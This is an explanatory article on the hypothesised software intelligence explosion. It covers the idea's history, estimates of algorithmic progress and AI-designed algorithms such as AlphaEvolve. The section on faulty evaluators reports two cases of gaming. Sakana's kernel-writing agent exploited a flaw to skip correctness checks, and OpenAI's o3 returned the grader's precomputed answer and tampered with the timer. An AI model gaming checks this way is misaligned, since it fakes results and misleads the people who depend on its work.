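# The software intelligence explosion: AI systems that improve AI algorithms

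## What is a software intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the next round of research faster, and progress keeps accelerating without any new computer chips. It is one version of an older idea, the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Nobody has observed a software intelligence explosion, and AI researchers disagree about whether one is possible.

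### How AI systems get made, and what makes them better

The most important systems here are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first phase, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a vast body of internet text, while an algorithm compares each prediction with the real word and adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions. This can take months in large data centres. A shorter phase, fine-tuning, then adapts the model to a role such as answering questions, and developers increasingly use it to build new skills as well.

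Running a trained model, which means giving it a request and letting it compute a reply, is called inference. Anyone who has the model's parameters and enough chips can do it. Training and inference both use compute, the arithmetic work that chips supply, but training a model takes vastly more of it than running one copy does. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025; R&D is research and development), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that enough compute to train a leading model of that time could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. A company that trains the first AI able to do a researcher's job would therefore get a very large staff of artificial researchers more or less at once.

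AI gets better for two reasons. The first is more compute, which developers obtain by spending more on chips or by waiting for better ones. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation and write working computer code.

The other reason is better software, in a broader sense than usual. Software here includes the architecture (how the network is wired), the training method, the data, the wording of prompts, the tools that let the model browse the web or call on other models, and the low-level code that controls the chips. Data counts as software because the question is what AI developers could still improve if their supply of chips stopped growing, and they could certainly improve their data.

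### Efficiency, capability and effective compute

Efficiency improvements are software changes that give the same performance for less compute. Forethought's example is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did roughly the same work faster and more cheaply. Capability improvements are changes that let a system do new things, or do what it already did better. The standard example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying GPT-3.5, a model that was good at continuing text, to hold an informative dialogue.

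Efficiency is the easier of the two to reason about, because efficiency gains can substitute directly for more hardware. In a made-up example, one copy of an AI researcher running in a data centre needs 10 units of compute per second.

| | Compute the chips supply | Compute one copy needs | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Twice the chips | 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
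| Twice the efficiency | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |

Doubling the efficiency of the software gives the owner the same 200 researchers as doubling the chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes the same relation as L = CA, where L is the amount of AI labour, C the compute and A the efficiency, and builds his model of the feedback loop on it. Efficiency gains multiply, so after four doublings one data centre can do the work of sixteen running the original software, without any new construction.

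The same arithmetic applies to training. If training efficiency doubles, a developer can finish a three-month run in six weeks, or it can train for the full three months with twice the effective compute and usually get a more capable model. Efficiency improvements can therefore be turned into capability improvements, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Forethought notes that developers do both, and that they get much more excited about the more capable model.

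Capability improvements that do not come from efficiency are harder to quantify, because there is no natural unit for converting something like ChatGPT's conversational manner into extra chips. Eth and Davidson adopt the convention that a capability improvement "doubles" the software if it raises the AI's total cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This makes the mathematics work but leaves open how to measure such an improvement. Many models avoid the difficulty by counting only efficiency. Ord points out that a model in which A is efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of artificial workers grows but their intelligence does not. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could always work on intelligence too.

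### The hypothesis

Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI can do every task of AI research and engineering without people. They call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and their test is whether the systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. With the stock of chips held fixed, these AI researchers look for software improvements. Each improvement lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones, who then look for the next improvement. The hypothesis is that under these conditions progress would accelerate, with each doubling of software quality taking less time than the one before.

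Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant to isolate the effect of software. They do not expect chip production to stop, and they say that continued growth in hardware would make an intelligence explosion more likely. They make this assumption because sceptics had tended to argue that AI progress could not run away, since chips take a long time to design and manufacture. That objection fails if software improvements alone are enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

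The hypothesis does not require progress to accelerate forever. A fixed set of chips can presumably support only so much intelligence, so the process must slow down eventually, but people disagree about how far it would get first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord, who works with equations that have this property, is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will literally happen. The equations are meant to approximate progress only for a limited period.

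Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with this one.

**Recursive self-improvement** is the general term for AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Its meaning varies widely. Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* keeps the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), includes even systems that revise their own outputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), whose authors include two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids using the term in a technical sense because its usage is so inconsistent. The paper instead examines whether the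 feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems can keep capabilities accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is already under way, but a software intelligence explosion is a much stronger claim.

**A one-off speed-up.** Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months, and then AI assistants make research three times as fast. Efficiency now doubles every two months. If the doubling time stays at two months, progress is faster but not accelerating. Full automation might bring no more than this. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that the arrival of ASARA would cut the doubling time from around six months to a month or two, after which progress could speed up further or slow down. The outcome depends on whether the research staff grows faster than new ideas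 get harder to find. Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, and AI software has shown roughly that for years with humans doing the research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) conflates this with acceleration in the definition it gave interviewees, in which each generation of AI arrives faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth".

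Much of the improvement in AI since GPT-2 has come from larger data centres. AI could eventually speed this up too, by designing chips or automating the factories that make them. Those feedback loops could also produce an intelligence explosion, but not a software one, which is driven by AI systems improving AI algorithms.

### From Good to Eth and Davidson

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could do it better than humans can, and could design better versions of itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

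The argument is missing a premise, because the fact that a machine can design a better machine does not establish how much better the new one will be or how long the design will take. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the previous one, the total improvement approaches a limit and the gain is modest. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

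Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devoted *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to this gap. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking, and whether the return holds up when it reinvests again.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was using the reactor to frame the question, not to argue from analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He sketched three possibilities for AI. If k is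 below 1, good ideas run out so fast that millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one, which he called a fizzle. If k is just above 1, AI raises growth gradually, much as past technologies have. If k is far above 1, the result is Good's explosion. He defended the last of these, but he also said that nobody understood cognitive algorithms the way Fermi understood neutrons.

In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the AI rewrites its own software, but it also buys or steals more hardware and before long builds faster processors. Earlier mathematical treatments relied on hardware improvements. Ord traces the key equation to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000, both of whom modelled AI labour speeding up the improvement of computer chips. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson asked whether the feedback loop would still run if hardware stayed constant. They also tied Yudkowsky's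 question to data by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" under constant hardware, and that nobody could be confident either way. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that most terms in this literature are coined once and never reused, but lists Eth and Davidson's "software intelligence explosion" and "ASARA" among the few that other writers have adopted.

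### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of this history, AI did almost none of the work of AI research, so the loop was only theoretical. That has changed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation GovAI released in September, collects the evidence. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

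According to figures from Anthropic, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more informative. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how much research labor full automation would add. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, or roughly one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their low estimate is 2 million, compared with the thousands of people the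 leading companies employ today.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than current models do. Forethought had suggested that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

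Researchers were taking the prospect seriously before these figures came out. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample leans towards people who already cared about the topic, because the interviewers found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Academics in the sample were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

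Observers disagree about what the present use of AI in research amounts to. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that some see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Both camps can accept the Anthropic numbers, because a tool can write most of the code without making progress self-reinforcing. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though the newest systems were probably getting close.

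## How much of AI's progress comes from better algorithms?

Outside estimates put software's share of recent AI progress at very roughly 40 to 55%, and Anthropic's chief science officer puts it higher. Estimates of the speed of software progress vary much more. Depending on the method, the estimated yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance ranges from less than 2-fold to 9-fold.

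### Holding performance fixed

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a 2019 system matches a 2012 system's test score with a tenth of the training compute, algorithms have become ten times as efficient at that task. Researchers call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain. They measure compute in arithmetic operations rather than dollars or hours, so faster and cheaper chips do not affect the result.

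Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI published a well-known early measurement of algorithmic progress in 2020. They tracked how much compute it took to train a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less compute than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold.

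Newer models had both better algorithms and far more compute, so this statistical fit to historical data can't easily separate the two effects. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Most people want AI to do more than predict text, but tests of more useful skills often stop distinguishing between models within a year or two, as scores approach 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. Because the sets of tests given to different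 models overlap, the method can compare models that never took the same test.

To separate software from compute, they assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises per unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

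The estimate of 6 is uncertain. Each family has only four models, and the choice of family changes the result a lot. The original LLaMA implies 5-fold a year, LLaMA 2 implies 4-fold and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. (When k is low, extra compute improves models little, so the formula attributes more of the improvement to algorithms.) Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, they got 9-fold a year with a range of 3 to 40.

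### The price of running a model

These measurements all concern training. The number of artificial researchers that a fixed set of chips can run depends on the efficiency of inference.

In 2025, Hans Gundlach of MIT and his colleagues used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to estimate how fast inference efficiency was improving. They tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and removed the part of the decline that came from better hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their result as 1.17 log points a year, which is a yearly factor of e^1.17, or about 3.2.

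Since this figure comes from a small set of models over a short period, Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates of training efficiency to get 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold, a year. This combined estimate mixes different quantities. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which makes it cheap to run but not to train.

### Gains that grow with scale

A compute-equivalent gain is easiest to interpret if it is the same at every scale, so that a technique that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it does not for the most important improvements.

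The researchers first ran ablations, which means they removed a component from a system, or put back its older version, and measured the effect. They started from a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and varied one component at a time: the activation function, how the network tracks word order, the normalisation of its internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. For each version, they measured how much compute it took to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

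The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gives a total of 21.7-fold. But when the researchers compared the complete modern system with an LSTM, they measured a gain of only 7.9-fold. Generous allowances for untested innovations, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

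Next, they looked for the missing gains at larger scales. They trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components put back to early versions, and an LSTM, each over a range of sizes. As compute grows, a model's loss falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor roughly follows k·C^(−a), where C is now compute and the exponent a sets how fast the loss falls. If two algorithms have the same exponent, one needs a constant multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss, but if the exponents differ, that multiple grows as a power of compute. For example, if the better algorithm's exponent were 20% larger, every thousandfold increase in its compute would multiply its advantage by about 4.

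The modern and retro transformers had nearly identical exponents, so years of refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent was worse. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the trend gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM.

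The other improvement that depends on scale is a rule for how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 a paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, using a model called Chinchilla, found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform similarly at the sizes Kaplan's team studied, but DeepMind's rule does increasingly better as training runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching to it had improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023.

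All other changes contributed another 2.6-fold, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up gains that multiply. But for small training runs of 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain implied by Moore's law.

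*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered this possibility in its appendix, where Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the exponents change over time. This barely improved the fit, so they left the effect out. The controlled experiment is better evidence on this point, because it changes the algorithm while holding other things constant. The figure of 352 is less certain. The largest transformer in the experiment had 29 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion, and a small error in an exponent produces a large error when the results are extrapolated that far. Researchers have also spent far less effort on learning to scale LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

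Suppose developers make no further discoveries and train the same kind of transformer on more compute every year. Their algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but would show no improvement if measured against an ordinary transformer. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless we know the reference algorithm and how fast compute was growing, which matters for any forecast in which the supply of chips stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months against their own recent algorithms, which would make this distortion much smaller.

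### Why the estimates disagree

The table converts the estimates to yearly rates. Where a source gives only a total, the conversion assumes steady progress.

| Source | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 15 months | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute, text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.8–5.3× |
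| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from experiments, for runs that grow over time | 2.1× | 11 months | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, for runs of 10^16 operations | 1.3× | 28 months | |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, many benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 5 months | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | The same, models with the best algorithms | 9× | 4 months | 3–40× |
| Gundlach's inference-price paper, as Tadepalli gives it | Inference cost, science questions | 3.2× | 7 months | |
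| Tadepalli | Pooled estimate | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.5–7.5× |

Some of the disagreement is statistical noise, as the ranges show, but the studies also measure different things. The lower language-model figures come from text prediction and stop in 2023, so they miss most of the later gains from work done after pretraining, including those from reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The benchmark study captures these gains, which is probably one reason its figure is higher. However, reasoning models cost more to run because they think for longer.

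The effect of better data is harder to measure. The ablations did not test it, and datasets are hard to compare because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Most older web datasets are within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, but the reported gain for DCLM, a newer dataset, is tenfold. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* notes that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of their compute. Nothing in Gopher's published algorithm obviously explains this. Better data seems the likeliest explanation, though the example does not prove it.

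Another omission is the engineering that keeps large clusters of chips busy. FlashAttention, for instance, reorganises a transformer's calculations to save time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so any method that counts operations misses this gain. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping utilisation steady is hard work as clusters grow. If a company's chips run at the same fraction of their theoretical maximum as last year, but in a much larger cluster, the company would seem to have bought more compute and made no algorithmic progress.

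### Software's share, and Anthropic's figures

Software's share of progress depends on how fast compute grew as well as how fast efficiency improved. In the 2012–2023 data, efficiency rose by a little over four orders of magnitude and training compute by about seven, so software supplied just under 40% of the growth in effective compute. In the benchmark data, the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 of that, or 54%. Whitfill and colleagues attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms, as Tadepalli reports. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The three figures are this close partly by luck, since the range on the benchmark estimate alone, 0.1 to 0.5 units, would allow anything from about a fifth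 to nine tenths.

People inside the companies have better data. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to him, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer, and public estimates have typically been too high. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

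backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has clarified the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that the word "most" allows for the largest models having used more.

If Kaplan is right, some outside estimates may be too low. The benchmark method infers the quality of a model's algorithms from its capability and training compute, so overestimating the compute means underestimating the algorithms' quality. This would bias the yearly rate only if the overestimates have grown over time, since a constant error cancels out. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

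Kaplan's article also shows how much pretraining loss can miss. It compares loss with a capability score that Anthropic bases on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the benchmark-stitching method. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
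| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, meaning it predicted text best, but the two reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A study that measured progress by loss would find almost none in either series. Better algorithms don't account for all of the improvement, though, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

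OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, so any of them could have caused the acceleration. Working out how much came from better algorithms would require knowing how much compute was used to train each model, which companies usually keep secret.

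## What algorithms has AI designed, and have they made AI better or cheaper?

AI systems have designed algorithms that make AI cheaper to train and run, but the published gains at the leading companies are small. The best-documented gain is a 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models. The most celebrated AI-designed algorithms, the matrix multiplication and Fourier transform results of autumn 2026, have no known use that makes AI faster.

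### How an AI system searches for algorithms

The standard example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person gives it a description of the problem, a working but usually unoptimised program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. For a routine that needs to be faster, the evaluator might check that the output is correct and time the program.

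AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens to natural selection:

1. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini Flash supplied a large number of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplied fewer, better ones.
3. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
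4. The correct programs with the highest scores go into a database, which supplies the material for the next round.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database keeps a variety of programs, because a search that kept only the best one would tend to get stuck on variations of one idea. The database can keep several separate populations of programs, or sort programs by properties such as length and complexity so that it retains different kinds.

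Google DeepMind built two narrower systems before AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game and learned to play it by reinforcement learning. AlphaDev (2023) applied the same approach to individual processor instructions and found faster ways to sort short lists. Its sorting code went into LLVM's standard C++ library, which many programs use. The speed gain was up to 70% for the shortest lists but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. Each system had to be trained for one kind of problem, whereas AlphaEvolve uses general-purpose language models, so it can work on any problem that a program can solve and an evaluator can score.

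The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that helps Borg, the software that runs Google's data centres, schedule work, according to the company's announcement (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, a figure that includes computing unrelated to AI. Google had used the rule for more than a year when it made the announcement, and engineers can read and debug it like any other code.

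AlphaEvolve also improved kernels, the low-level routines that carry out operations on a chip. One kernel used in training Gemini splits a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to choose the pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%.

Making the kernel 23% faster would shorten training by about 1% if the kernel took about 5% of training time. In a 100-hour run, the kernel's 5 hours would fall to 5/1.23, or about 4.1, and the whole run would take 99.1 hours. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 5%, because the other 95 hours would not change.

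Such a gain does not compound by itself. A second 23% improvement to the kernel would save about 0.8 hours instead of 0.9, and a third would save even less. The scheduling rule recovers the same 0.7% each year. To get more, someone has to choose another piece of code and write an evaluator for it.

Gains could still compound indirectly if more efficient training produced a better Gemini, which then made AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement, but a 1% gain is too small to have much effect. The previous section's pooled estimate is that AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, which works out to 1% about every four days. AlphaEvolve's language models also don't learn from the search, so finding one good kernel does not make them better at finding another.

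The savings in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. If most AI research saw similar savings, the effect on progress would be far larger than 1%.

### Results since 2025

Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the AlphaEvolve system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies (rules for what to discard from fast memory when it fills up), while a similar effort by people had taken months. The company also regularly uses the system in designing its AI chips.

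Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies, and some of them report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials design, made models that predict the forces between atoms roughly four times faster to train and run.

The same tool gave Google a 1% improvement and Klarna, a payments company, 100%. One likely reason is that Google's experts had already done a lot of work on its training code, which left less to improve. Another is that Klarna's figure covers the training of a whole model, while the 23% covers one kernel. Google DeepMind also chose which customers to write about and gave few details about their original code. These results are good evidence that AI can optimise ordinary machine-learning code, but weak evidence of how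 much room for improvement remains at the leading companies.

AlphaEvolve improves a program against a fixed score, but researchers have also tested AI agents on tasks closer to designing AI systems. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the speed-up of the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints about what the human record-holder had changed. However, they ran on models from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

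Liu and colleagues had more success with architectures. Their system, described in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), proposed new designs, wrote the code, trained the networks and analysed the results. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that it rated as improvements on existing ones. All 106 were variants of linear attention, a substitute that needs less computation than the mechanism transformers use to relate words to one another.

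The title overstates what the experiments showed. They used small networks because an automated search needs hundreds of trials that each take little compute, but small trials may not predict the results of large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic gains of the past decade came from changes whose advantage grew with scale. A search that ranks designs at small scale could miss those changes, and could select designs whose advantage disappears in a larger model.

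### When the evaluator is wrong

An evolutionary search maximises whatever the evaluator measures, so if code can score highly without doing the job, a good enough search will tend to find it.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote GPU kernels and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside engineers soon found that some of the impressive kernels did not work as claimed. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct output.

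METR found a similar case later that year with OpenAI's o3. When METR asked for a faster GPU routine, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the grading program had already computed and returned it. The code also interfered with the timer.

Better evaluators reduce the problem. When AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit for Google's AI chips, Google required the circuit to pass a separate check that it still computed the right function. However, building a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the scoring to steer the system towards valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results.

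Kernels are close to the ideal case for AI-driven improvement, which matters for a software intelligence explosion because some other improvements are much harder to test. A program can check in seconds whether a kernel's output is right and how long it took. Measuring whether a new training method makes a frontier model more useful is much harder and may require a large training run.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

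Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, takes up most of a language model's computing time. Multiplying two n-by-n grids produces n² entries, and the textbook method computes each entry as a sum of n products, so it needs n³ multiplications in total.

The exponent, here 3, describes how the number of steps grows with n. It leaves out any constant multiplier, so a method that takes n³ steps and one that takes 1,000n³ steps have the same exponent.

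In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that two 2-by-2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications instead of eight, though this takes more additions. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can be applied repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks. Doubling the matrix's width n then takes 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8, so the work grows as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81.

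Strassen's method, applied recursively, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but Computational Complexity's *Will Strassen's Matrix Mult Alg ever be practical?* (2022) notes that AlphaTensor's method works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that uses 48, the first improvement on Strassen's in that setting.

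A much larger step came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an internal model, including a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model worked mostly from a single prompt per problem and used an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution.

| Method | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
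|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 8× |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7× |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 2.792 | 6.93× |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371 | 5.17× |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76× |

OpenAI's proof showed that such algorithms exist but did not give one. Pass (2026) built an explicit one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. The idea is easiest to see with polynomials, which can be treated here as lists of coefficients, one for each power of z.

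Multiplying one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₍c+1₎ would normally take c + 1 multiplications. Pass does it with c, by multiplying A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. If you shift each result by one more power of z than the last and add them all up, the middle terms cancel, leaving only AP₁ at the low end and AP₍c+1₎ at the high end. When c is large enough, these two don't overlap, so you can read off AP₁ and then use the earlier results to work out the other products one by one.

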